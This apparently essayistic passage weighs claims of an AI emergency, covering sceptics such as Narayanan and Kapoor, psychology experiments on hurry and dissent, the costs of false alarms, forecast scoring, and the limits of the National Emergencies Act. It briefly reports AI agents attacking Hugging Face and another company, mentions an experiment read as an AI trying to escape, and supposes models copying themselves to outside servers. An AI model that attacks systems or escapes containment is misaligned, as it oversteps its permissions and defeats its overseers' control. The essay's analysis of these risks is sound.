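The best sceptical case doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between what a model can do in a laboratory, the products that firms build with it, and the much slower work of reorganising hospitals, courts and factories to use those products. They expect people to keep control of AI through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and good security, without drastic policies.

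A year earlier they had argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the risk from an asteroid using physics. Nobody has past cases or a tested theory of extinction by AI, so the percentages are just opinions.

They also want companies to publish enough for outsiders to check their claims. Their newsletter, Normal Tech, discussed Google's report that an AI agent had built an operating system for $916.92. It credited Google for disclosing the cost, but Google hadn't released the code or the agent's logs, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the agent had copied existing code.

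Some evidence from 2026 supports them. AI still seems to do much worse at real research than at test problems. METR's finding about Anthropic's acceleration, perhaps the most alarming of the year, is also one of the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence.

AI models improved faster over the year than most experts had predicted, which weakens the sceptics' case about the speed of technical progress. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they never ruled this out, because their argument is about how slowly the rest of society changes. That reply is stronger on jobs and economic growth than on loss of control, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do so without being widely adopted first. Still, OpenAI paused training after a later breach, much as an airline grounds its planes after an accident, and this is the kind of ordinary control the two sceptics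 have in mind. The two sides disagree about whether such controls will still work on much more capable models.

### Questions to ask someone who claims an emergency

We can ask whether a speaker would accept the same argument from an opponent, whether he can name a date or result that would change his mind, and whether he welcomes outsiders who want to check his claims. These questions don't require us to guess at his motives.

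Cruz's argument for racing does poorly. If a Chinese official said that China must avoid safety rules because America was ahead, Cruz would probably cite it as proof that China was reckless. He also names no result in his statement that would change his mind. He could have said, for example, that he would support mandatory safety tests if American models were still six months ahead of China's a year later. Outsiders can check part of his claim by testing the Chinese models that are public, but lighter rules would leave them knowing less about the American ones.

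Lifland and colleagues, who concluded in November that the industry must urgently pause or slow down, do better. They publish dates and probabilities, and members of their group have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. They are less clear about what would persuade them that superhuman AI researchers would be safe, and the case for a pause depends on that as much as on the date. If an opponent's forecast implied that every month of delay would lead to a million deaths, they would presumably want to examine it in public before anyone acted on it. They can accept the same scrutiny of their own case, because a pause that Congress votes on leaves time for it.

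Outside checking is harder for them, through no fault of their own, because their new forecast relies heavily on METR's study, and only Anthropic can let a second group of outsiders see what it redacted.

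## What hurry and threat do to judgment and dissent

Outside scrutiny of an emergency claim helps only if people under pressure still notice problems and listen to whoever raises them. Psychologists have studied whether they do, and whether hurry makes people more willing to lie or to sacrifice one person for the sake of others. There is some evidence that hurry makes people overlook things and lose patience with dissenters, but much weaker evidence that it changes their moral principles.

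### Seminary students in a hurry

In December 1970, two Princeton psychologists sent 40 trainee ministers, one at a time, to another building to record a short talk. An assistant told some of the students that they were late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned. The man was working for the experimenters.

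In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) report that 63% of the students with time to spare offered some help, compared with 45% of those told to go straight over and 10% of those who thought they were late. The groups were very small, and the 10% was one student out of ten.

About half the students were going to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, and 53% of them helped, compared with 29% of the others. The gap wasn't statistically significant, but in a sample of 40 even a large real effect can easily fail to reach significance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that thinking about the parable made no difference, although people often retell it as proof of that.

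Darley and Batson didn't think the hurried students were callous. Almost all of them said afterwards that the man might have needed help, but some hadn't realized this as they walked past. Others arrived looking anxious, apparently because they had chosen between helping him and helping the experimenter who was waiting. Batson and colleagues tested this second explanation in 1978 with 40 students in Kansas. Students who were late and believed the experimenter badly needed their data rarely stopped, while students under less pressure stopped much more often.

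The 1978 result is the more worrying one for people who think their work might save the world. An engineer rushing to finish a safety test may dismiss a colleague's concern about the data because so many people are depending on the test. She might be right to do so if the concern is trivial, but she won't find out whether it is unless she looks into it.

### Deadlines and dissenters

Kruglanski and Webster (1991) studied how groups treat a member who disagrees. In their first experiment, groups of Israeli scouts were choosing where to hold a work camp. One scout, following the researchers' instructions, argued for an unpopular choice either early in the discussion or close to the deadline. The others thought less of the dissenter when the dissent came close to the deadline.

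Groups were harsher on dissenters near a deadline, perhaps fairly, since someone who objects at the last minute could have spoken sooner. They were also harsher in two further experiments that used background noise instead of a deadline. Kruglanski and Webster concluded that both noise and deadlines make people want a definite answer, so they resent anyone who delays it. If that is right, an AI company that wants honest objections to a release should ask for them weeks before the launch.

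Hurried people may also punish the wrong person. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* used a game in which players could punish a partner after both had chosen whether to cooperate. Under time pressure, players punished fewer of the partners who had taken advantage of them and more of those who had cooperated. They also became more inclined to punish regardless of what had happened.

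Groups can learn to handle dissent better under pressure. In a 1979 study of flight crews, Ruffell Smith found that most errors came from how the crew worked together rather than from a lack of individual skill. Airlines now train junior pilots to challenge a captain who is making a mistake, even when the crew has only minutes to act.

### Whether hurry makes people sacrifice others

The best-known psychological theory predicts that fear and hurry make people less likely to act as naive consequentialists. According to this theory, people quickly and intuitively reject harming someone, and need time to work out that the harm would save more lives. *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making* describes hurried people as in a state of "cognitive busyness", in which they rely more on these intuitions.

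Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, tested the theory in two small experiments, with 67 and 80 people. They limited the time to answer in the first and told participants to answer quickly in the second. Hurried people gave fewer consequentialist answers, but only in dilemmas where they would have to harm someone directly and opinions were sharply divided.

*Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* suggests a simpler explanation, that people under time pressure may just say "no" to a hard question. In most of these dilemmas, "no" means that nobody breaks the rule. It can have the opposite effect in a meeting where a manager asks "Does anyone object to the launch?", because "no" then lets the launch go ahead.

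A much larger experiment found no clear effect of time pressure. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, gave 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States four dilemmas. Half had to answer within 35 seconds, and the other half had to wait 35 seconds before answering.

| Is it right to... | Said yes with a 35-second limit | Said yes after a 35-second wait |
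|---|---|---|
| switch a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five? | 66% | 59% |
| push a stranger in front of the trolley to save five? | 25% | 15% |
| divert poisonous fumes so that they kill one patient instead of three? | 59% | 55% |
| throw a dying man out of a lifeboat to save the rest? | 46% | 51% |
| Average | 48.6% | 45.3% |

The difference in the averages was small enough to be due to chance. The clearest single result went against the theory, since hurried people were more willing to push the stranger.

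Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, also found a change in that direction. Among 119 Japanese students, 52.9% chose to sacrifice one person when they answered quickly, 43.7% when they deliberated, and 37.0% after a group discussion. This gives mild support to the idea that people should consult others before doing harm. But the same students answered all three times, and people may change their answers just because they are asked again.

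Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The studies variously limited people's time, distracted them, tired or stressed them, or encouraged them to reflect. On average, people who could think more gave slightly more consequentialist answers. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, or about two percentage points on a question that divides people evenly, and it fell just short of statistical significance. Small studies with the opposite result seemed to be missing from the journals, and when Rehren corrected for this, the effect fell to about zero.

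Threat hasn't shown a reliable effect either. Tinghög and colleagues describe a study of 65 people in which those who faced a stressful test before answering were less willing than the rest to harm someone directly to save others. But when Rehren pooled the studies that had stressed people, exhausted them or kept them awake, he found no effect distinguishable from chance.

Most of these dilemmas involve only a few lives. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* cites work in which the effect of time pressure depended on whether killing one person would save five or 500. The average result may therefore not apply to someone who believes that billions of lives are at stake.

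### Whether hurry makes people lie

In *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)* (2012), Shalvi and two colleagues asked people to roll a die in private and report the number, which decided their pay. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but a group that reports many more sixes than chance would produce probably includes some cheaters. People who had to report quickly seemed to cheat more. The widely cited study would be a good argument against hurried decisions if it were right.

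Hurry probably doesn't make people more dishonest. *Does Honesty Require Time?* (2020) describes two preregistered attempts to repeat the second experiment in a 2012 paper by Shalvi and colleagues, which had found more cheating under time pressure. The original experiment had 72 participants, while the new ones had 428 and 297. Neither found more cheating under time pressure. The larger attempt's results were about 16 times as likely if hurry had no effect as if it had one. Capraro in 2017 and Lohse and colleagues in 2018 had found that hurry made people more honest.

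These attempts didn't test Shalvi's other suggestion, that people cheat more when they can justify it to themselves. That suggestion matters more for AI emergencies, because a campaigner who fakes a result to prevent extinction may have had months to think about it, and he has a ready justification however long he takes.

### Choosing a principle to fit the conclusion

People can also reason badly when nobody is hurrying them. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) asked 88 Californian students whether it was right to push a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 musicians. In one version, the man was named Tyrone Payton and the musicians were the New York Philharmonic. In the other, he was named Chip Ellsworth III and they were the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The names were meant to suggest that the first man was black and the second was white.

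Politically liberal students were more likely to agree that sacrificing an innocent person for the greater good is acceptable when the victim had a stereotypically white name, Chip. More conservative students showed no clear difference. A second experiment, in which 176 people judged a lifeboat dilemma, found a similar result. Yet 92% of those asked said they would have given the same answers if the victim had been of another race.

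In an experiment with 144 students about the Iraq war, conservatives shifted their principles. They were more willing to excuse an attack that killed civilians as a side effect when American troops killed Iraqis than when Iraqi insurgents killed Americans.

These experiments are directly relevant to the corrupted-hardware argument because they suggest people adopt or drop "the ends justify the means" depending on whether they like the result. But the evidence is weaker than five successful experiments might suggest. Psychologists usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time. For four of the five main results, the figure was between 3% and 5%. Small studies of a real but modest effect should sometimes fail, so five successes in a row, most of them narrow, are a reason to suspect the true effect is smaller than it appears. In one experiment,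 the researchers also tried to influence people by having them unscramble sentences with patriotic words, a technique that has often failed in other laboratories.

One of the experiments suggests a way to guard against the bias. When 38 students judged both versions of the trolley case, they gave almost identical answers, but the case they saw first influenced which principle they applied to both. Someone deciding whether a safety campaigner may deceive Congress should therefore first ask whether an AI company may deceive Congress to prevent a ban it sincerely believes would be disastrous. If she starts with the campaigner she likes, she may end up excusing both.

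### From seconds to years

A person who expects transformative AI in two years can think about a decision for a day, sleep on it, and ask a friend, so she isn't under the kind of pressure that Tinghög's participants faced. Applying laboratory results to her is a long extrapolation, because nobody has run an experiment in which people spend years believing that the world is about to end.

Some results probably extrapolate better than others. Long emergencies contain many short deadlines, such as a product launch, a vote in Congress or the last day to apply for a grant. A safety team with two days to review a model is in much the same position as the scouts, and may well treat a late objector the same way. After the launch, the team can go back to what it missed, if the harm is still reversible.

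Uhlmann's results don't depend on hurry, so having more time is no reason to dismiss them. Someone with years to defend a plan can find more arguments for it and more friends who agree.

The studies of sacrificial dilemmas give no good reason to think that believing in short timelines makes people more consequentialist. An emergency argument can persuade someone who is calm, so if those who believe in short timelines do break rules more often, they may do so because they accept different premises or have chosen colleagues who share their fears.

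### How much to suspend in a long emergency

Anna Salamon's 2022 essay *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* gives two principles for deciding how much of normal life to put on hold. She bases them on her own reasoning and observation rather than on experiments.

How hard it makes sense to push depends on the time-scale. People can get more done today by skipping sleep, meals and exercise, running up credit-card debt, or calling in favours from friends. Salamon describes this as borrowing from the future. Staying awake may make sense for someone who wants to do as much as possible about a problem in the next five hours, but someone who wants to do as much as possible over the next year should probably sleep.

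Suppose a researcher can work 50 hours a week indefinitely, or 80 hours a week for six months, after which she burns out and does nothing for the rest of the year. The sprint gives her 2,080 hours of work in the year, while the steady pace gives her 2,600. She gets more done by sprinting only if the work has to be finished within about 42 weeks.

Salamon's second principle is that it matters how well you know what would help. If you will lose your home unless you pay the mortgage, you know exactly what to do, and it may be worth working very long hours at a mind-numbing job. But if you don't know what would solve the problem, she thinks you should mostly keep up your general abilities, even when the problem is very important and time is short. Your health, skills and friendships are more likely to help than whatever you would gain by sacrificing them to act on a guess.

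She applies both principles to AI. She wouldn't be too surprised if the most dangerous period came within a couple of years, or more than thirty years later. But her conclusion depends more on the second principle. She thinks people have a poor understanding of how to make AI safe, and that many people exhausting themselves on one plan might therefore contribute at least as much, even within five years, by building general capacities.

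Salamon's list of useful capacities begins with people being able to trust each other's words. It also includes integrity, practice at finishing projects and working in groups, scientific and engineering skill, and the ability to love and to laugh. She wants people to do the obvious research on AI safety where they know what it is, but she doesn't want them to abandon their hobbies or their hopes of having children. She admits that this last view is probably the hardest of her opinions to justify.

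Her argument has weakened somewhat since 2022. People now have more specific ideas about what might help, such as outside testing and a law to slow development, and many forecast timelines are shorter. Someone who expects superhuman AI researchers next year shouldn't start a five-year degree to help control them, but would still benefit from sleep and from being believed by colleagues.

The same principles apply to suspending rules. A safety team that skips its usual review or lies to a regulator also uses up something it will need later, trust that may take years to rebuild. That might be reasonable if the team had hours to act and knew the plan would work, but it fails both of Salamon's tests if the team has a year and the plan is doubtful.

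### Objections inside AI organisations

Managers at AI companies have sometimes cited urgency as a reason not to act on employees' concerns. In October 2022, Microsoft cut its ethics and society team to about seven people. John Montgomery, a vice-president, told the team about the change in a meeting, a recording of which was obtained by the technology newsletter Platformer. He said the pressure from the company's leaders to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly was "very, very high". When an employee asked him to reconsider because of the team's worries about harm to society, he said he probably wouldn't, because the pressure was still the same. Microsoft laid off the rest of the team the following March, though it kept other staff who worked on responsible AI.

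At the same time, Google was in a hurry because ChatGPT had taken it by surprise. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that staff who tested Google's chatbot, Bard, had begged the company not to release it, and that Jen Gennai, who led the responsible-innovation group, had overruled her team's finding that it wasn't ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited experimental launch. If her account is right, the objections changed how Google released Bard but didn't delay the release.

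Fear can also shut down discussion in groups that want to slow AI. Jessica Taylor used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In 2021 she wrote that people had discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, saying that open discussion might make it arrive sooner. This is one person's account, and other members of the community disputed parts of her essay. But if people can't discuss how near the danger is, they can't correct a mistaken forecast, and everything they do in a hurry depends on it.

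Dissent has also worked. In 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had given some departing employees only seven days to sign agreements like the one Kokotajlo refused. After his refusal became public, OpenAI dropped its threat to former employees' shares and released many of them from their promises not to criticise the company. The seven-day limit was unrelated to when AGI would arrive, and nothing terrible happened when OpenAI abandoned it.

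Objectors partly won a larger dispute at OpenAI. In December 2024, the company announced a plan to loosen its nonprofit's control over its business, saying it needed to raise more money than it had imagined. The following April, a group that included former employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. In May, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control, though critics still doubted how much control it would have in practice. Unlike the employee at Microsoft, who could only ask his manager to reconsider, this group had appealed to officials who could have taken the company to court, so OpenAI had to listen.

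## What false alarms cost

A false alarm is a warning of a harm that then doesn't occur, whether or not the warning was reasonable at the time. An engineer who objects to an AI launch and turns out to be wrong may be ignored the next time she objects. People who warn the public about AI face the same problem, and some critics say they have already cried wolf, a phrase people now use for honest mistakes as well as lies.

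### How many false alarms a wolf is worth

Suppose a village loses an hour's work whenever its shepherd calls for help, and a wolf attack would destroy sheep worth 100 hours of work. If calling always saves the flock, he can raise up to 99 false alarms for every real one before the village would do better without him. So he should call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 1%. Most of his warnings may then be false even if he judges the chances perfectly.

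But the neighbours who respond may own few of the sheep. If an attack would harm them only ten times as much as a wasted trip, they should come only if at least one alarm in ten is real. If only one in twenty is real, it makes sense for them to stay at home, even though the shepherd is still sensible to keep calling.

A campaigner who asks for a pause in AI development is in a similar position, because she would lose little from it. Most of the losses would fall on companies, investors and patients waiting for a drug that AI might discover. They would die too if AI killed everyone, but they would lose more from a delay than she would, so they can reasonably ask for better evidence.

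A false alarm can also weaken the response to the next one. If each false alarm cuts the response by 10%, about 59% of it remains after five, because 0.9⁵ is about 0.59. A smaller loss per alarm makes an enormous difference over time:

| False alarms so far | Response left if each costs 10% | Response left if each costs 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 67% |
| 99 | 0.003% | 14% |

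Suppose the shepherd knows that another wolf will certainly come one day. At the 10% rate, a false alarm costs the village an hour's work today and 10 hours' worth of sheep later. If *p* is the chance that a wolf is there now, he should call only if

100*p* > 1 + 10(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 10%, not 1%. The case for frequent warnings therefore depends on how much trust people actually lose.

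### Tornado warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates, adjusting for other differences. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical gap between areas.

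Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting until they are surer, but then people get less notice. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and notice mattered about equally, so the National Weather Service couldn't expect to save lives by trading one for the other. It has since cut its false alarms, but in doing so it has missed more storms and given shorter notice, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

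Casualty figures don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 weather events. Their results imply that where a county's false-alarm rate was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone took protective action were about 18% lower. But the survey's response rate was only 11%, and they urged significant caution. Most interviewees also thought false alarms were rare in their area, though the true rate was usually above 50%, and it is hard to see how people could be reacting to false alarms they hadn't noticed.

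Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) got a different result in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which used four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people had acted on a warning. Those who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, people mostly reported relief and gratitude. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to heed later warnings, although 44% said they would be more critical of them.

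Deaths are better evidence than surveys, because people often misremember what they did. But Simmons and Sutter had to infer behaviour from deaths, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways they didn't measure. False alarms probably cause some deaths, but far fewer than the fable suggests. The counties that Lim and colleagues studied averaged about 11 false alarms in five years, yet residents thought roughly 65% of alerts were accurate.

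Trust in warnings about AI could be more fragile than trust in tornado warnings, because nobody has ever seen an AI take over the world. Everyone knows that tornadoes exist, and people whose town is spared today may see the next one on the news.

### Climate predictions that expired

Dated predictions of climate catastrophe are a closer parallel. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) collected 79 of them, going back to 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 had passed their dates without the predicted catastrophe.

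This doesn't show that climate change is harmless. As Rode and Fischbeck point out, an apocalyptic forecast has no earlier cases to draw on, and we only observe such forecasts failing. If one had come true, there might be nobody left to record it. The same is true of predictions that AI will kill everyone, so we can learn less about the danger from a run of failed predictions than we could learn about the chance of rain from a run of failed rain forecasts. We can still learn a lot about the forecasters if they claimed to be certain of the date.

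Rode and Fischbeck also found that forecasts which mentioned uncertainty had a smaller online presence. Scientists mentioned uncertainty much more often than non-scientists did, so the public mostly heard from people who sounded sure. Scientists who present a united front may make the consequences seem more serious, but Rode and Fischbeck think they may also lose credibility.

### What people actually predicted about AI

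Critics often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, as a false alarm. The company withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. News outlets reported that OpenAI thought the model was too dangerous to release, and people later misremembered this as a warning about the end of the world. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The fear was exaggerated for GPT-2, but delaying the full release by nine months as a precaution did little harm.

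In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, often called the pause letter, asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but it gave no date for a disaster and didn't say that the next model would cause one. The companies did not pause and no such disaster followed, so critics count the letter as a false alarm.

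People can ask for a precaution without predicting a disaster, just as someone can buy a smoke alarm without expecting a fire that night. But anyone who asks a whole industry to stop at once implies that the risk is large enough to justify stopping, and critics can fairly dispute that. Amodei, for one, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023.

In December 2024 one supporter of AI safety asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, and got none that qualified. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many were sympathetic, so this is weak evidence that no such predictions exist. But the critics who complained of false alarms hadn't cited any either.

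The search did turn up some embarrassments. In 2023 a think tank proposed strict rules for models that might pose an existential risk, but set the threshold so low that the rules covered models already in public use. A popular social-media account described a laboratory experiment in a way that, according to one of the experimenters, implied that an AI had tried to escape in the real world. Others thought the summary was fair.

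Few predictions have failed so far, partly because most of the deadlines haven't arrived. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might be 5 to 20 years away, so nobody can call that a false alarm before 2043. Kaufmyn's prediction of one to three years will run out in 2028, the year Valentine chose for reconsidering.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI takes over AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI then kills nearly everyone. The group said 2027 was a plausible date and close to the single most likely year, but not a confident prediction. Kokotajlo's own median estimate for AGI was 2028 at the time.

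The group has since changed its forecasts in both directions. By November 2025, Kokotajlo said AGI would come around 2030. In early 2026, the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, events predicted for two years after publication would take about three. In November 2026, the group moved its forecast earlier again, predicting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

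People who change their forecasts when the evidence changes and publish their own mistakes deserve more trust than people who do neither. But many readers remember only the title. Yudkowsky thought the title gave up credibility in 2027 to get attention in 2025. He has complained for years about people trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs". He hadn't told the group about his objection because he didn't expect that to make a difference. One of the authors replied that they had interviewed him early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. In hindsight, that author preferred another candidate, *What Superintelligence Looks Like*.

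Others defended the title *AI 2027*. If AI has obviously changed the world by the end of 2027, hardly anyone will hold the title against the writers, and if it hasn't, calling the scenario *AI 2029* wouldn't have helped much. People who sincerely believe the date is near also give others a chance to correct them when they say so publicly.

Refusing to name a date doesn't fully protect Yudkowsky either. A critic pointed out that he had bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would end the world before 2030, and had tweeted that young children might not live to see kindergarten. Readers could reasonably infer a date from those statements. Yudkowsky had also ridiculed people who expected AGI around 2050. The critic thought that if AGI arrives after 2037, those people's explicit forecasts will look better than Yudkowsky's implied ones.

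### Whether the warnings backfired

In mid-2023, soon after many leading scientists and AI executives signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, one researcher who shared their concern warned that the campaign might have succeeded too early. If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, people in 2028 would remember the fuss of 2023 as silly, just as the real danger approached. Politicians who had risked their reputations once would be reluctant to risk them again.

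Others replied that AI would keep doing astonishing things, so nobody would think the alarm had been unfounded. The researcher conceded that this was plausible, even likely. Both sides had a point. In 2025 and 2026 White House officials and their allies did dismiss the belief in imminent AGI as a mistake, but by November 2026 public concern was growing again and several AI companies were asking to slow down. This was partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, which persuaded people more than another letter would have.

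Marcus thinks false alarms about AGI have already done harm. He argues that people who said AGI was near made governments want the technology so much that they took it by force, and he gives Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic as the example. He also fears that armies will use unreliable AI because they believe the hype, and that nobody will listen when real AGI arrives. Still, he says that even 10 or 20 years wouldn't be long to prepare.

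The claim about Hegseth is possible but weak, and Marcus himself qualifies it with "perhaps in part". The Pentagon already used Claude in its classified systems and didn't want a supplier to limit how it did so. Hegseth could have made the same demand even if he had never heard of superintelligence. AI companies had also been promoting the idea of a race with China to governments since 2017, so campaigners aren't solely to blame for the hype.

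Marcus also quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the doomers' forecasts have been wrong "nearly without exception". That is too strong, because AI has recently improved faster than most forecasters expected. Marcus wrote in 2025 that AGI within two or three years was implausible, and that forecast can't be checked until 2028 either.

### Warnings that people ignored

Fear of false alarms can also do harm. In January 2014 forecasters gave Atlanta clear and timely warning of a snowstorm, but officials who remembered earlier false alarms kept schools and government offices open. About a million drivers then tried to leave the city at once on icy roads, causing an 18-hour traffic jam, according to Everyday Psych's *Weather People Psychology*. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that in Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, sirens had gone off by mistake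 so often that people stopped going to the evacuation site.

A correct warning can also look like a false alarm for years. In 1998 Smith Dharmasaroja, a former head of Thailand's weather service, warned that a tsunami could strike the country's south-western coast. Officials accused him of scaring away tourists. A tsunami struck in December 2004 and killed more than 5,000 people in Thailand.

People are quicker to criticize forecasters for false alarms than for false reassurance. But if transformative AI arrives in 2028, forecasters who told governments to expect it in 2050 will have deprived them of years of preparation. A fair record of wrong AI forecasts has to include reassurances as well as alarms.

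### When a warning works

If people act on a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning looks like a false alarm afterwards. In the 1990s programmers realised that many computers stored years as two digits and might treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent years and billions of dollars fixing their software. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the "millennium bug" had been a hoax.

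Little went wrong at Y2K, largely because programmers had fixed the problem. But some countries that had spent much less also had few failures, which suggests that part of the money was wasted. Comparing countries that prepared to different degrees is the best way to tell whether the preparations prevented a disaster or the danger was never real.

A worldwide pause on AI would leave no country where development had continued to serve as a comparison. If Congress and other governments stopped AI development in 2027 and nobody died, supporters would say the pause had worked and opponents would say it had never been necessary. Research on existing models could help a little to settle the question. For example, if a model repeatedly tried to escape from sealed test environments, that would be evidence that the pause had prevented harm.

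### Probabilities, ranges and conditions

The obvious way to protect credibility is to say how uncertain you are. Some campaigners object that politicians don't act urgently on hedged warnings, and that only technical experts care if a confident forecast fails. One campaigner who puts the chance of doom at about 90% said he would accept the damage to his reputation if everyone survived.

Rode and Fischbeck's finding about online presence gives them some support, but an experiment on weather warnings is evidence against them. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide over many trials whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. They found a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect among 354 participants (InsuranceNewsNet, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New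 Research Suggests*, 2015). People were more likely to trust and follow a warning that included a probability (Insurance Journal, *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance*, 2015).

These findings are compatible because one is about getting attention and the other is about keeping trust. Sounding certain may help a campaigner who needs a single vote next week, but it probably won't help one who expects to be warning people for ten years.

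Probabilities also make it possible to grade people fairly. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A lower average is better. Suppose three people forecast ten separate dangers, and two of the dangers occur:

| Chance given to each danger | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 |
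| 20% | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.80 |

The person who said 20% scores best, even though eight of the ten events she warned about didn't happen. The person who dismissed every warning scores slightly worse, and the person who was sure of every one scores far worse. We can't score forecasts of extinction this way, since it can happen only once, but we can score forecasts of lesser events, such as when AI will complete a month-long task or break into a company's computers.

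Ranges help for the same reason. A forecaster who gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 70% chance by 2040 hasn't been proved wrong if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2029, and she can say in advance how much that would change her forecast. But a range can be so wide that no result would count against it, and a forecast of "some time this century" protects the forecaster's credibility mainly by telling people very little.

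A conditional warning doesn't need a date. An evaluator could say that if a model copies itself to an outside server in more than one test in a hundred, its developer should stop training more powerful models until it can prevent the copying. She would ask for a stop only if a model crossed that threshold, and people could then repeat the test before deciding, without having to agree about when AGI will arrive.

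## Who may declare an AI emergency, and under what limits

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency" and demanded that Congress act immediately. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he pointed to recent disruptions in air travel, banking and email, which he thought could be "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns". He conceded that AI might turn out well without new laws, but said he would rather be safe than sorry.

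Sanders wanted Congress to pass the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Representative Casar had announced in September. The bill would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI, and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison and companies with a "corporate death penalty". A new agency would supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence, and the United States would use treaties and export controls to stop other countries from building it. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office presents the bill partly as a way to hold AI companies to their promises, including Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company has since dropped.

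The bill's definition of superintelligence is very broad. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders's office, it covers any system that can match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Most writers would call that AGI, and a prosecutor might argue that some existing models already qualify. The pause also has no fixed end. It lasts until the new agency has written its rules, so a president could prolong it by never setting up the agency, or end it quickly with weak rules.

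The bill has been stuck in the Senate Commerce Committee since September, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. It would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### Why the speech changed no law

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, printed in the U.S. Code as *Declaration of national emergency by President* (2018), emergency powers take effect only when the president declares an emergency. Sanders therefore lacked the authority to trigger them by declaring one.

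A president who declares an emergency gains only the powers that Congress has written into other laws. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, by the watchdog group POGO, counts more than 130 such powers. In August 2023, for example, President Biden declared an emergency over the progress of "countries of concern", meaning China, in technologies including AI, and used it to restrict American investment there. But no law defines "emergency", as WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* points out, so a president could declare one to speed AI up as well as to slow it down.

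Congress passed the Act because emergencies were staying in force after their causes had ended. In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated ones still in force, including a banking emergency that Franklin Roosevelt had declared in 1933, as Becky Little recounts for the History channel. Under the Act, each emergency lapsed after a year unless the president renewed it. The Act also required Congress to consider ending each one every six months, and Congress could do so by simple majorities, without the president's agreement.

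These safeguards have mostly failed. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress couldn't bypass the president's veto in this way. Congress treats the six-monthly vote as optional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*. Presidents also keep renewing emergencies, and the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted 91 declarations under the Act, more than half of them still in effect. The oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of November 1979, and the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* records its latest renewal in November 2025.

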